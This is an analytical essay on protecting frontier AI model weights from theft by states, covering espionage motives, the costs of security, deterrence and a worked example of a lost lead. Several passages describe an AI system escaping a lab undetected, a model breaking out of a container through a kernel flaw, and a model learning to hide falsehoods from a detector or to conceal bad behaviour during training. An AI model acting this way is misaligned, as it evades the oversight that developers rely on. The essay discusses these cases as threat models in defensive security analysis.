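The first of Ladish and Heim's three reasons for expecting states to attack AI labs was military. They wrote that the United States, China, Russia, Israel and many other countries were acting as if present and near-term AI could improve their strategic weapons. Their examples were air and water drones, submarine and missile detection, and hacking tools.

Ladish and Heim acknowledged that none of this necessarily leads a spy to a lab working on AGI. A state that considers AGI too distant to be useful might steal from weapons makers instead. But they expected the labs to produce more useful applications as they came closer to AGI, including some that would matter to governments. They suggested that OpenAI's Codex and DeepMind's AlphaCode, which write computer programs, might help with hacking. They also wrote that China had used automated propaganda against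 Taiwan's elections in 2018 and might want a model like GPT-3 for that purpose.

The claim about Taiwan was too confident. The International Republican Institute's *Detecting Digital Fingerprints* (2022) reported that several governments and intelligence agencies had asserted that China interfered in the 2018 local elections, but that nobody had publicly shared clear evidence linking the disinformation to people on the mainland. Taiwan's own digital marketing industry also played a large part in political disinformation there, mostly for money.

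But the same research gives some support to their guess about GPT-3. People spotted mainland accounts that spread false stories about COVID-19 in Taiwan partly because the writers had a poor grasp of how Taiwanese Mandarin differs from the mainland variety. A model that wrote convincing Taiwanese Mandarin would remove that clue. GPT-3 was trained mostly on English text, so it would have been a poor choice, but a propagandist could reasonably have wanted its successors.

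The second reason was money. AI companies of all kinds had raised 216.6 billion dollars in investment, of which companies explicitly pursuing AGI had raised at least a couple of billion, or about 1 per cent. Ladish and Heim thought that industrial espionage would be especially attractive where the victim could not easily detect the theft or enforce its rights. On these figures, a purely commercial spy had many targets besides the AGI companies.

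They worried most about the third reason, which was that states might come to believe that AGI itself was strategically important and try to get it before their rivals did, as they had with nuclear weapons. Nick Bostrom had discussed the strategic implications in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and armies and intelligence agencies could read the same arguments that had persuaded the effective altruism movement.

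This reason is somewhat at odds with the assumption that a thief would be careless. Bostrom's book is largely about how AGI could go wrong, so a government that learned from it why AGI matters would also have come across the reasons for caution. It might still decide that letting a rival build AGI first was the greater danger. Ladish and Heim's argument depended on something like this being true, but they did not defend it.

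Ladish and Heim stated explicitly that all three reasons depend on what governments believe. States will try to steal a model they overestimate, even if it turns out to be useless, and will leave alone a decisive technology they fail to recognise. The threat to a lab could therefore rise suddenly when officials change their minds, even if the lab's models stay the same. People who publicly explain the strategic value of AGI may also help create the threat they fear, an implication Ladish and Heim did not discuss.

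### Suppliers and governance researchers

Ladish and Heim expected attackers to target the companies that supply labs with computing power and software, as well as the labs themselves. They reasoned that an attacker could get into a lab's systems through a supplier, and might also want to steal the supplier's own designs, especially if an export ban kept the attacker's country from buying the product.

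Ladish later used the theft of the F-35 fighter plans to explain the first motive. Many companies worked on the aircraft, and the hackers broke into some of the less secure ones, then used that access to reach others. A lab that rents its computers and builds on other people's software is similarly exposed to attacks through its suppliers.

The other group on the list, which included Heim, was researchers who study how governments and companies should manage AI. A state might spy on them too if it thought they knew something about unreleased systems. Ladish and Heim thought it would be most interested in national organisations and those with military connections. Such researchers often work at universities or small institutes, which have less security than a lab, but they do not usually have access to model weights, so an intruder would mostly learn about plans and opinions.

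### The model as an attacker

To make the danger concrete, Ladish and Heim recommended Gwern's short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), which they considered compelling and which includes what they called plausible security failures. An AI system escapes from a company during a training run while the researcher responsible is asleep, and a 50-terabyte transfer triggers no alarm because the company's staff are used to far larger ones. No state steals anything, so the story illustrates poor monitoring better than espionage. It also suggests a limit to the idea that large models are easier to guard, since a lab that moves enormous files every day may not notice one more.

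For a similar reason, Ladish and Heim thought security specialists had something to teach people working on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. They drew on two posts about the "security mindset" by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Engineers usually ask how to make something work, but someone with this mindset asks how it could fail if an intelligent opponent were searching for weaknesses, including ones nobody yet knows how to exploit.

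One of their examples was a code-writing model whose abilities are uncertain. A developer might think that running it in a Docker container, which separates a program from the rest of the computer, solves the problem, but a container ordinarily shares the computer's kernel, so the model may be able to escape through a flaw in the kernel. In the other example, developers have a tool that detects when a model says something its internal workings represent as false, and they use the tool's output to train the model to stop. The model may become more truthful, or it may learn to represent falsehoods in a way that the tool misses, leaving the developers without their best means of noticing them.

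This part of the essay gives a lab an additional reason to hire security specialists, one that Zabel and Muehlhauser had also mentioned. It does not bear on whether a state can steal the weights, and it would hold even if no government took an interest in AGI.

### Easy measures first

Ladish and Heim wanted the labs to start work on security immediately, because it is hard to add to a system that is already built. The first measures were cheap: up-to-date devices and software, end-to-end encryption and strong multi-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password to log in. They called these an excellent first step with a high return. Later measures would cost more and involve difficult trade-offs. They called staff training and background checks essential, since people are usually the weak point.

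The cheap measures mostly address the easier part of the problem. A physical security key defeats a SIM swap because there is no text message to intercept. End-to-end encryption keeps outsiders from reading staff messages in transit, but it does little to protect model weights on a running server, because the processor has to decrypt the weights to use them.

Background checks address the threat from states more directly, but they give a lab another set of sensitive files to protect from the same attackers. Ladish described in his talk how Chinese state hackers stole 22 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management. The records included forms on which applicants for security clearances had disclosed their debts, relationships and foreign contacts. Employers collect such information to find out whether anyone could blackmail a candidate, and a spy who steals it can use it for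 blackmail.

Ladish and Heim proposed that organisations important to AGI should be about as secure as national governments. The F-35 and personnel records cases suggest that even this would not be enough against the strongest attackers. They chose not to recommend specific controls beyond the basic ones, and instead stressed awareness of the threat and investment in secure infrastructure. They also promised a second post on how to start a career in security. Leaving out specific controls was reasonable in a general appeal, because different organisations need different defences. But a lab's managers could have accepted the whole argument and still not known what extraordinary security would cost, or how to tell when they had achieved it.

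### Testable predictions

Ladish and Heim gave no dates or numerical probabilities for their expectations, and some of these are only claims that something could happen. The following are specific enough to compare with later events.

1. States would increasingly target organisations developing AGI. Ladish and Heim called this "quite likely". A documented intrusion by a state at a frontier lab would support it, while the absence of one would be weaker evidence against it, because such intrusions can stay secret.
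2. The attacks would become more persistent and more sophisticated, and the labs would need much stronger security as a result.
3. As the labs came closer to AGI, some of their products would become useful to states, for example in hacking or propaganda. Anyone can check this without knowing about a single theft.
4. Attackers would go after suppliers of chips, computing power and software as well as the labs. The Nvidia breach had already shown that criminals would do this, so the open question was whether states would do it in order to get at AI.
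5. States might spy on AI governance researchers, possibly with tools like Pegasus. This was among their most tentative predictions.
6. A lab that made only an ordinary effort would fail to keep out a determined state. Testing this takes either a discovered attack or a realistic trial by outside experts.
7. Theft would help less cautious developers and intensify competition. The part about AGI is untestable until someone builds it, but the theft of a lesser model could show whether the thief removes its safeguards and whether rivals speed up in response.

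## Objections to putting lab security first, and the replies

Few readers of the 2022 essay disputed that states would come to want advanced AI. Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong argued about what better security could achieve, and much of the later debate covers the same ground. People often treated three questions as one: whether a lab can keep a capable state out, how much money and time the attempt would take, and whether success would be good for the world. The answers can differ, since someone might think protection is possible but ruinously slow, or affordable but harmful.

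### Whether a lab can keep a state out

One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought labs could protect themselves against most attackers, but saw no way to keep the best-resourced states from stealing at least the source code. Such a state could recruit an insider or go through a supplier. The reader concluded that the major powers would need some other reason to hold back, such as a treaty or a form of mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still retaliate. Another reader doubted that even the biggest technology companies could stop a motivated attacker backed by a permanent member of the UN Security Council.

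Ladish agreed that an ordinary small or medium-sized company would fail. He thought an extraordinary effort might succeed, but called this an untested hypothesis. He argued that it was worth testing because many plans for making AGI safe depend on the developer keeping control of the model. That is a good reason to fund trials, but it doesn't show whether they would succeed. By 2024 Ladish was more confident. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, he said "I think we can solve it", though he expected it to take some work.

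On LessWrong, a reader who had worked at two of the largest technology companies thought that a lab would need one state's help to keep out another. Even the CIA and the National Security Agency had not detected every mole. In this reader's ideal design, the organisation makes its own hardware, runs software it has mathematically proved correct, and gives no individual full control of any machine. Any change needs the approval of M out of N people, where M is larger than the worst-case number of moles.

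The approval rule can do a great deal. In the earlier made-up example of 31 people, an attacker had about an 80 per cent chance of compromising at least one. The chance of compromising at least three is

$$1-\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{31}{k}(0.05)^k(0.95)^{31-k}\approx 20\%,$$

and for at least five it is about 2 per cent. A lab that requires five approvals before anyone can copy the weights could therefore survive having a few spies on its staff. But software has to enforce the rule, and an attacker who breaks that software needs no approvals. The same reader complained that labs build their tools from large, loosely checked public packages. Even the two companies with far better defences had to trust that Intel and AMD were not compromised.

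Later evidence supports the objection that a lab needs a state's help. RAND wrote in 2024 that the highest level of protection was not yet possible and would require assistance from the national security community. According to the Forum's automatic summary of *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, government involvement is probably necessary, and reaching the top level could take five years of research and development. People still disagreed about whether a lab could succeed even with such help.

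In a later online exchange, one participant defined "state-proof" security as giving a top-priority Chinese effort an 80 to 90 per cent chance of failing to steal the weights within two years. RAND describes such an effort as involving about 1,000 experts working for years, a budget of up to a billion dollars, and access that the state has built up over decades. Another participant, who had worked in formal security, replied that nobody could protect a file in use against that for two years, and that no company would accept the isolation and supply-chain controls RAND described. In this person's experience, organisations refused when they heard what high assurance required, then adopted a much weaker substitute and called it equivalent.

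Neither side could cite a trial, so the percentages are opinions. But even security that met the definition of "state-proof" would give limited protection. Let $q$ be the probability that a lab withstands such an effort for two years. If the risk stays constant, the probability of lasting five years is $q^{2.5}$, or 57 per cent for $q=0.8$ and 77 per cent for $q=0.9$. If three labs hold comparable models and face independent attempts, the probability that all three last two years is $q^3$, or 51 and 73 per cent for the same values of $q$. Security at this level would allow time for safety work or negotiation, but nobody could rely on it indefinitely.

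Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5, Miles Brundage, who had co-written OpenAI's 2019 report on releasing GPT-2, returned to the question in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. He used "security doomer" for people who think that nobody can protect AI systems from sophisticated state attackers, or that protecting them would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He granted that states can spend heavily on a single attack. The operation behind Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, reportedly cost around a billion dollars.

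Brundage replied that labs could protect less by focusing on model weights. He suspected that guarding most algorithmic secrets would cost too much, because a researcher can remember one and pass it on in a sentence or two. Weights are far too large for that, and almost nobody, even inside the lab, needs a copy of them to use the model. A data centre could therefore let questions in and answers out while making it very hard for the weights to leave.

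The size of a model's weights gives only limited protection against theft. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up 2 terabytes, which would take about six months to send over a connection of 1 megabit per second, but a popular service needs a much faster connection. If it produced 500 billion tokens a day, an invented figure, at four bytes each, it would send out 2 terabytes of legitimate text every day. A limit on total volume would then be useless, and the defenders would have to check what was leaving. Brundage suggested allowing only approved kinds of queries and responses, up to a daily volume, and reviewing anything else. An attacker might still disguise weights as ordinary answers. A model that a lab uses only for its own research is easier to protect, since most of its output can stay in the building.

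Brundage also argued that security sometimes works. Nobody has stolen a nuclear weapon and used it on New York, although some people would like to, and companies routinely protect the cryptographic keys that secure internet connections depend on. The comparisons are imperfect, because copying a model file, unlike stealing a warhead, leaves the original in place, and a key is tiny and needs far less hardware than a large model that answers questions all day. But they do show that organisations can keep very valuable things both secure and usable when they spend enough, which is all Brundage needed to show to counter the claim that this is impossible.

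Brundage's proposal also depends on confidential computing, which was not ready. This technology keeps data encrypted in a computer's memory and decrypts it only within a protected part of the chip, so even someone who controls the rest of the machine cannot read it. It would help protect weights even while a server is using them. Brundage wrote that by all accounts the available versions could not handle models as large as those companies were selling, and that nobody had tested them enough against serious attackers. Shlegeris (2024) was hopeful for another reason. In *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*, he argued that labs will have powerful AI helpers by the time security matters most, and that these could make defence much easier.

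### What protection costs

The former technology worker on LessWrong also objected that security is expensive and usually slows an organisation down, so a lab that takes it seriously may lose the race to one that does not. In that case, a security campaign would lead to the least careful developer getting AGI first, which is the outcome Ladish and Heim wanted to prevent.

Brundage attributed the delay to companies' incentives. Restricting access to the weights makes it harder for some employees to contribute, and dividing knowledge into compartments means fewer people see each research problem. Staff complain even about using a company phone, and they may leave for a competitor if the company annoys them too much. A breach may not hurt the company if the public never learns of it, even though it harms the company's users and country. A company acting in its own interest will therefore spend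 too little on security.

How much a delay matters depends on its size. If a lab leads its closest rival by $L$ months and security slows its progress by a fraction $s$, a rival continuing at full speed catches up after $L/s$ months. With a three-month lead, the rival catches up in six months if the slowdown is 50 per cent, but takes five years if it is 5 per cent. Brundage thought that no company was more than a few months ahead, and that a 50 per cent slowdown would be untenable, but he said that most single measures would slow a lab much less. The objection is therefore persuasive against imposing every measure at once, but weak against the basic measures that Ladish and Heim recommended first.

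Anthropic came to accept a version of the objection for the more expensive measures. On 24 February, Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its scaling policy, a voluntary framework that ties safeguards to the danger of its models. In the policy, Anthropic worried that the developers with the weakest protections could set the pace, and that responsible developers would then lose their ability to do safety research. It said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. It separated the steps it planned to take regardless of its competitors from a more ambitious set that it recommended to the whole industry but would not promise to follow alone.

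According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the second group included the fourth of RAND's five security levels. GovAI's initial reaction to the new policy was "rather negative", though it stressed that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard and had promised to match competitors' better ones where the cost was similar. In a personal account of the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The episode shows that fear of falling behind affects what a lab will promise, but it does not show that the fourth level would have made Anthropic fall behind, and a company has an obvious interest in believing so.

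*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) put the burden of security considerably higher. It called security against a superpower implausible, mostly because of what it would do to the companies. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote that closing every route for espionage could take years of extreme focus. They said that Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, and that many other researchers would struggle to get a security clearance. They argued that if the companies removed these people, the talent would go abroad, and those who remained would have to move to an isolated site.

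Brundage agreed that the companies could not require clearances for everyone. But under his narrower goal of protecting the weights, a lab that keeps its researchers away from them has less need to vet every researcher. It would still have to vet the people who maintain the machines, and a spy among the researchers could still take ideas. The figures from *Superintelligence Strategy* are strong evidence that a lab cannot protect everything it knows, but much weaker evidence that it cannot protect one large file of weights.

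Brundage also thought companies could share the cost. He wanted governments to pay for research on confidential computing, offer tax credits to chip makers and consider the availability of such features in their own contracts. Governments and philanthropists could also fund open-source examples of a secure API that lets employees query and adjust a model without being able to remove it. Each lab would still have to adapt the examples to its own systems, but if the work makes good security cheaper for every lab, the careful ones lose less by adopting it. Brundage admitted that nobody knows how far the price could fall, so the answer to the second objection also depends on an experiment.

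### What a thief would gain

Security is worthwhile only if theft would do serious harm. One LessWrong reader doubted that it would, since very little of the research that advances AI spreads through espionage. Another reader, on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked which secrets were worth keeping when labs published most of their methods. Good open-source versions of GPT-3 and of DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, already existed.

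Ladish replied that the leading labs were slowly becoming more cautious about publishing, and that he expected this to continue as models became more powerful and easier to misuse. He added that he was unhappy with the current situation and considered many labs irresponsible in what they published. His forecast could still be correct even if the readers were right about 2022. The first reader's observation also applies mainly to ideas, not to finished weights that a developer has kept private.

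Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* is a short list of possible motives for the theft. Banerjee thought a state such as Russia would make little money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices. If the stolen model was not yet public, OpenAI could release it at a lower price. The thief could instead sell a copy to another government, which might pay more than 100 million dollars. But the price would be low if open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, were only a couple of months behind.

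Banerjee also expected the weights to reveal the model's architecture but little about how to train a better model. An exception would be a model trained on the developer's internal documents, because the thief could then question the model about them. A reader doubted that current models contain such information, but thought that the stolen file's format and the weights themselves might reveal something about the architecture and the training data. This disagreement matters less if Banerjee is right that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the algorithmic secrets too.

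The most valuable target on Banerjee's list is a model that its developer uses internally and has not released. If the model made AI research five times as fast, a state that stole it and had enough computing power could speed up its own research by a similar factor, and might overtake a country that had been ahead. The theft would then be dangerous even if the thief never sold access or learned how the model worked. Banerjee also noted that a thief could remove the safeguards and use the model for surveillance or weapons development, neither of which requires a lead in research.

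This analysis narrows the case for security and makes it more convincing. States have little reason to steal an old model with close public equivalents, but an unreleased model that speeds up research could be worth a great deal to them. By the earlier reasoning about outgoing data, such a model is also easier to defend. The objection that labs publish most of their work anyway is weakest for models of this kind.

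A thief might also get much of what it wanted without breaking in, through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy some of its abilities. Brundage accepted that this is hard to prevent without making a product less useful, but he thought that people exaggerated its effect. He had not seen anyone prove that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly on outputs from OpenAI's o1, and even if it had, R1 did worse than OpenAI's best models on various tests. Distillation also requires the model's outputs, so it is less useful against a model that nobody outside the lab can query.

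Brundage wanted theft to cost much more than building an equivalent model, which is a lower bar than perfect protection. If each attempt costs $C$ and succeeds with probability $p$, and attempts are independent, a state should expect to spend $C/p$ to succeed. At 300 million dollars an attempt and a 10 per cent chance of success, that is 3 billion dollars, so a state that could train an equivalent model for 1 billion dollars would do better to train it. But Brundage also pointed out that training costs were rising, and every rise makes a more expensive theft worthwhile. A state that cannot buy enough advanced chips may also be unable to train an equivalent model at any price, though it would still need chips to run a stolen one.

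### Spying as a source of stability

Even cheap and effective security might be bad for the world if spying makes states safer. The first Forum reader suggested that a developer would be less tempted to neglect safety if its government's spies reported that competitors were far behind. Spies could also check whether other countries were keeping to an AI treaty. The reader still expected better security to do more good than harm, but a commenter on *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* saw no support for prioritising the prevention of espionage.

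The reassuring effect depends on what the spies find, since in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of races a narrow lead makes the leader less careful. Spying on a treaty partner is useful in either case, because it can expose a violation. None of these benefits requires stealing the weights. A government can get them by learning how many chips a rival is using or how well its newest model performs. The objection therefore applies mostly to hiding a project's existence, which is a separate policy from protecting its weights.

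Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a strategy on the idea that rivals should be able to interfere with each other's AI projects. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt once ran Google and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. Their strategy concerned superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built it might use sole control of it to dominate every other state, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. Either risk would give rivals a reason to stop the project before it finished.

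They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and thought it already existed. A state begins by spying on a rival's project, and at most companies a zero-day in the iPhone or the messaging program Slack would be enough to do this. It can then sabotage the project covertly, for example by corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. It can escalate to open cyberattacks on cooling or power systems, missile strikes on data centres and, in the extreme case, threats against targets unrelated to AI. Because each state expects its rivals to respond this way, none gains by racing for a monopoly.

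On this view, very strong security could be destabilising. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences by treaty in 1972, because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to strike first. Similarly, a state that could no longer spy on a rival's AI project or quietly disrupt it might assume the worst and bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommended security strong enough to stop well-funded terrorists and ideological insiders, but not the most capable states. They thought publicly releasing a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction might be far more dangerous than a superpower stealing it.

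*Superintelligence Strategy* accepts Ladish and Heim's claim that a capable state can get into a lab, and treats this as useful because a rival can then sabotage a model before it is finished. But an opening that allows sabotage may also allow theft, which gives the thief a working model. The paper itself lists stolen weights among the covert attacks on its ladder of escalation. If the thief's security is worse than the victim's, the model could reach the terrorists whom the strategy is meant to exclude. A lab may also find it difficult to install defences that stop insiders and terrorists but still let foreign intelligence services in.

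Deterrence also requires states to interpret events correctly. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that training runs often have unpredictable results, which makes sabotage harder to detect. But the same uncertainty could lead a government to blame a rival for an accidental failure and retaliate. A spy might also mistake an ordinary commercial model for an attempt to gain dominance. To reduce this danger, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed that states agree in advance on the steps of escalation, build data centres away from cities and use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections.

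An AI system might carry out those inspections. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a summary of the strategy, describes one that would examine a rival's code and report only whether the project complied with the rules. If it worked, a state could protect its weights from theft and still reassure its rivals, which would remove much of the conflict between lab security and deterrence. But the inspector was speculative, and both states would have to trust it. Until one exists, the deterrence argument is a serious reason to avoid hiding large AI projects completely, but a weaker reason to leave their weights easy to copy.

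Another reader wondered whether the risk of theft was already keeping companies from spending a billion dollars on a single model. If so, better security could speed up the race by protecting the investment. A second reader replied that studios spend hundreds of millions of dollars on films that anyone can copy, and that companies could insure against the loss. The growth in training costs that Brundage described suggests that any deterrent effect from the risk of theft was weak.

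### Secrecy, concentrated power and open weights

Some people fear theft less than they fear the concentration of power in whoever controls the best model. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, opponents of export controls on AI chips claimed that the controls would concentrate power and enable a single world government. Their paper criticizes this position, so it may not present it as supporters would. But the concern also applies to secret weights, and the paper itself gives reasons to take it seriously. It warns that a state with a monopoly on superintelligence could remake world affairs on its own terms, and that AI surveillance might support a totalitarian regime that nobody could overthrow. A government that helped a lab guard its model would also gain influence over that lab.

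Theft is a poor remedy for the concentration of power in one developer, because it spreads power only to those with the best spies, who may be no more accountable than the developer. Courts, elections and competition between companies can limit a developer's power without giving a copy of its model to a foreign intelligence service. Protecting weights does make these limits more important, because it removes one way a monopoly could end.

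*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* warned that secrecy can also prevent outsiders from discovering that a model is dangerous. Researchers can test a released model's behaviour through an API without holding its weights, though some research requires examining the weights directly. Unreleased models, whose theft Banerjee thought most valuable, are harder to check because outsiders may not know they exist. A lab could admit a few trusted examiners under the controls that apply to its own staff, but the public would have to rely on their judgement.

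Publishing the weights would solve the problems of both access and theft, since, as the commenter on *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* observed, there is no espionage without secrecy. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, supporters of open release argue that it creates no real security threat even if China or terrorists use the models, because AI helps defenders more than attackers. For instance, a software company could find and fix flaws in its software before a hacker using the same model found them.

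The argument for openness becomes stronger if labs cannot keep out the most capable states, because closed weights would then deny the models to universities, small companies and poorer countries without stopping those states. Hendrycks and colleagues replied that closed weights would also keep the models from terrorists, who are much more likely than a superpower to release a biological weapon. They thought attackers had the advantage in biology and in hacking critical infrastructure, where repairs can be slow or expensive. Brundage valued some open models and did not want every AI system to be closely guarded, but expected that some weights would always need protection because of their cost, their sensitive training data or the tasks they performed.

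Whether to publish a model's weights therefore depends on what the model can do. If it would give attackers little help, publication may bring large benefits at small risk, and there is then no reason to guard the weights. If it could help a small group cause a catastrophe, the risk that a superpower might steal it does not justify giving it to everyone else. But a developer has to decide before it knows everything the model can do, and only a decision to keep the weights private can be reversed later.

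## Security in the strategy essays and interviews of 2022 and 2023

Ladish had worked in security before turning to AI strategy, whereas Holden Karnofsky came to security by asking what a careful company should do if it was close to building something dangerous. Karnofsky had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and then Open Philanthropy, where Zabel and Muehlhauser worked when they wrote their 2019 post. He did not claim technical expertise. He saw his job as working out whom to believe, and credited much of the substance of his essays to researchers such as Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman. The essays therefore show how far the worry about theft had spread among strategists, but they add little independent evidence that it was justified.

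In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, published in August 2022, Karnofsky (2022) asked what developers could do if transformative AI arrived soon, in a world much like the present one. By transformative AI he meant, roughly, systems that could automate most of what people do to advance science and technology. In a sequel he imagined a company called Magma that could build such a system within a year and had between six months and two years before anyone else was likely to deploy one. Security was one of Magma's four goals for that period, along with alignment, deals with competitors, and work that would benefit everyone.

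In December 2022 Karnofsky compared AI development to a race across a minefield in which a single mine could endanger all the runners. He listed six things careful developers and governments could do, one of which combined security with decisions about what to publish. By February 2023 he had a list of four, and strong security was a separate item, alongside alignment research, standards and monitoring, and successful but careful AI companies. *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, presented the same four as a "playbook".

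Security was easy to add to such a list because it suited people with very different fears. Karnofsky thought security mattered to people worried about AI pursuing its own goals, about weapons or about how people might treat digital minds. In another interview, collected in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), the policy specialist Tantum Collins agreed that strict security for frontier models could unite people worried about national security with people worried about extinction, though such agreement is easy until someone has to pay for the security.

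Karnofsky also had a family interest in the companies he was advising. He disclosed that his wife, the president of Anthropic and a former OpenAI employee, held equity in both. Open Philanthropy was the largest funder of 80,000 Hours. The conflict of interest matters most for his claim that the world would benefit from a successful, careful AI company, and he told listeners not to trust him to recommend one. It matters less for what he said about security, because security costs a company money, though compulsory standards might burden a newcomer more than an established lab.

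### How theft uses up a lead

Karnofsky divided developers into cautious and incautious ones. He hoped the cautious developers would always have enough combined power to stop the others from deploying dangerous systems, or to limit the damage. Cautious developers could not simply abstain, because the incautious ones would then have the more powerful AI. They had to stay ahead while still going slowly enough to avoid causing a disaster themselves.

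Developing AI carefully takes time, partly because tests might not reveal the danger. Training that punishes bad behaviour could teach a system to hide it until people can no longer stop the system. A developer can look for such problems only until someone less careful is about to deploy something similar, so its lead determines how much time it has for safety work.

Those months might be very valuable. Once AI systems can do research about as well as people, a developer can run many copies of them on safety research. Karnofsky thought that a few months of this could yield the equivalent of thousands of years of human research. For example, 12,000 copies working at human speed would do 3,000 years of work in three months. He disliked leaving the safety problem to systems that nobody yet trusted, but thought it might succeed.

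A thief who copies the weights and has enough chips can run as many automated researchers as the developer, remove their safeguards, and use them to build a more powerful system instead of a safer one.

Karnofsky wrote that a business normally needs reasonable protection against hackers, but not necessarily the ability to resist a well-funded attack by a state. A company would therefore need reasons other than profit to build that stronger protection.

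### A worked example of a lost lead

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a developer finishes training a powerful model twelve months before its nearest rival and plans six months of safety work before using it. The rival will use its own model as soon as it has one. If nobody steals anything, the developer finishes the safety work six months before the rival has a model, and can spend that time using the safe model for defence, such as finding and repairing security flaws.

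Now suppose that a thief copies the weights at the end of the second month. Let $t$ be the month of the theft, $d$ the months the thief needs to get the model running, $c$ the months it spends on safety, and $w$ the developer's planned months of safety work. The developer finishes ahead of the thief by

$$m = t + d + c - w$$

months. If $m$ is negative, the thief is first.

| Case | $t$ | $d$ | $c$ | $m$ |
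|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless thief with chips ready | 2 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Careless thief short of chips | 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Thief as careful as the developer | 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Careless thief, delayed three months by better security | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the first case the thief is using the model in month three, when the developer has done half its safety work. The formula does not include the developer's original twelve-month lead, and a two-year lead would not have helped either, because a theft makes the head start over honest competitors irrelevant.

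The result depends heavily on how careless the thief is and how many chips it has, as the table shows. It also assumes that the model is already worth stealing in month two. An early copy is worth less if most of the model's dangerous abilities come from later training.

If the developer discovers the theft, it may abandon the rest of its safety work, much as the leader does in the race model used in the atomic espionage study. If it doesn't notice the theft, it will go on believing it has ten months left.

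A further assumption is that one careless user is enough to cause a catastrophe. Karnofsky was not consistent about this. He said that in almost every good future he could imagine, nobody evil stole the weights. But when Wiblin listed early theft among the things that had to be avoided, Karnofsky said some theft might be tolerable if safe systems greatly outnumbered the stolen ones, as law-abiding people outnumber criminals. On that view, $m = -3$ is bad but may not lead to catastrophe.

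The last row illustrates the point he pressed hardest, that security is not all or nothing. A three-month delay lets the developer finish, even if the thief's abilities and intentions are unchanged. "Months can be a very big deal," he told Wiblin. Security can also help without being certain to stop the thief. If a state succeeds in any given month with probability $p$, and the months are independent, the chance of no theft in the first five months is $(1-p)^5$, which is 17 per cent for $p = 30\%$ and 59 per cent for $p = 10\%$. A lab with a 10 per cent monthly risk of theft is not secure by any ordinary standard, but it is far better placed than one with a 30 per cent risk.

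This reasoning holds only if partial measures can still affect the outcome. Someone as pessimistic as Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Karnofsky took to put the chance of doom at 98 or 99 per cent, would have little reason to care about three months. Karnofsky thought Yudkowsky was much more likely to be wrong than right, and that a good outcome was possible even with a fair amount of bungling.

Karnofsky also suggested that by the time a thief succeeds, the developer might have a better model. Sella Nevo, who worked on RAND's study of model weights, pointed out in an interview that having a better model helps only against some uses of the stolen one. It makes no difference to someone who wants to use the stolen model for a terrible act. It does reduce the benefit to a country that wants an economic advantage, although the theft could still put that country years ahead of where it would have been.

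### What a lab could do in 2022

Karnofsky was not an expert on the practical question of how many months a lab could gain. 80,000 Hours asked Nova DasSarma, Anthropic's lead systems architect, about it in an interview recorded on 31 March 2022, a month before Ladish and Heim published their essay. DasSarma was responsible for the company's security and its computing clusters. Ladish's later account of a part-time security team of two did not include her, but neither account mentions anyone who worked only on security.

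Wiblin suggested that nobody had a reliable way to stop an advanced, well-funded attacker from stealing data. DasSarma thought that was "kind of right", and described a recent attack on Apple's messaging service that, like some versions of Pegasus, needed no click from the victim. The attackers exploited an old image compression format in which a file can specify its own patterns. They combined these into logic gates, the basic components of a processor, and built a working computer inside the software that unpacked the image. The defences she suggested were to give phones access to as little as possible, or to do without them.

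She expected deception to work more often than such feats. For example, an attacker might befriend an employee at a party, get into the building and plug in a USB stick. The victim could be someone as junior as a guard whose phone connects to the office wifi, and people with the most access are often the hardest to fool. This weakens the calculation given earlier for a lab where only three people can read the weights, since an attacker may start with somebody else and gain further access from there.

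DasSarma put much of her hope in detection. If all the staff are in San Francisco and somebody opens files from Nebraska, software should raise an alarm. Labs also save many intermediate copies of a model during training. She advised encrypting these copies and moving them to storage that takes hours to retrieve them, with an alert if anyone tries to do so. Theft would still be possible, but both measures give defenders a chance to interrupt it, which fits Karnofsky's emphasis on delay.

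The strongest protection DasSarma discussed was a secure room like those in which the American military develops software. Guards check everyone who enters, metal in the walls blocks radio signals, and outside devices are banned. Developers need their own copies of the documentation and code libraries they would otherwise get online, and each copy could bring in a vulnerability. This setup works for a finished program that someone can carry out, but not for a system that must answer customers' questions all day. As a compromise, she proposed keeping most of the system in a protected area and having it communicate with the outside world through one small, carefully checked program.

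Ladish and Heim thought good practice could have prevented the Nvidia breach or made it much more expensive, but she thought a company of that size probably couldn't have prevented it. She was also less troubled by the loss. Unlike model weights, chip designs are hard to use without engineers who can turn them into chips, and Nvidia will have moved on by the time a thief has caught up.

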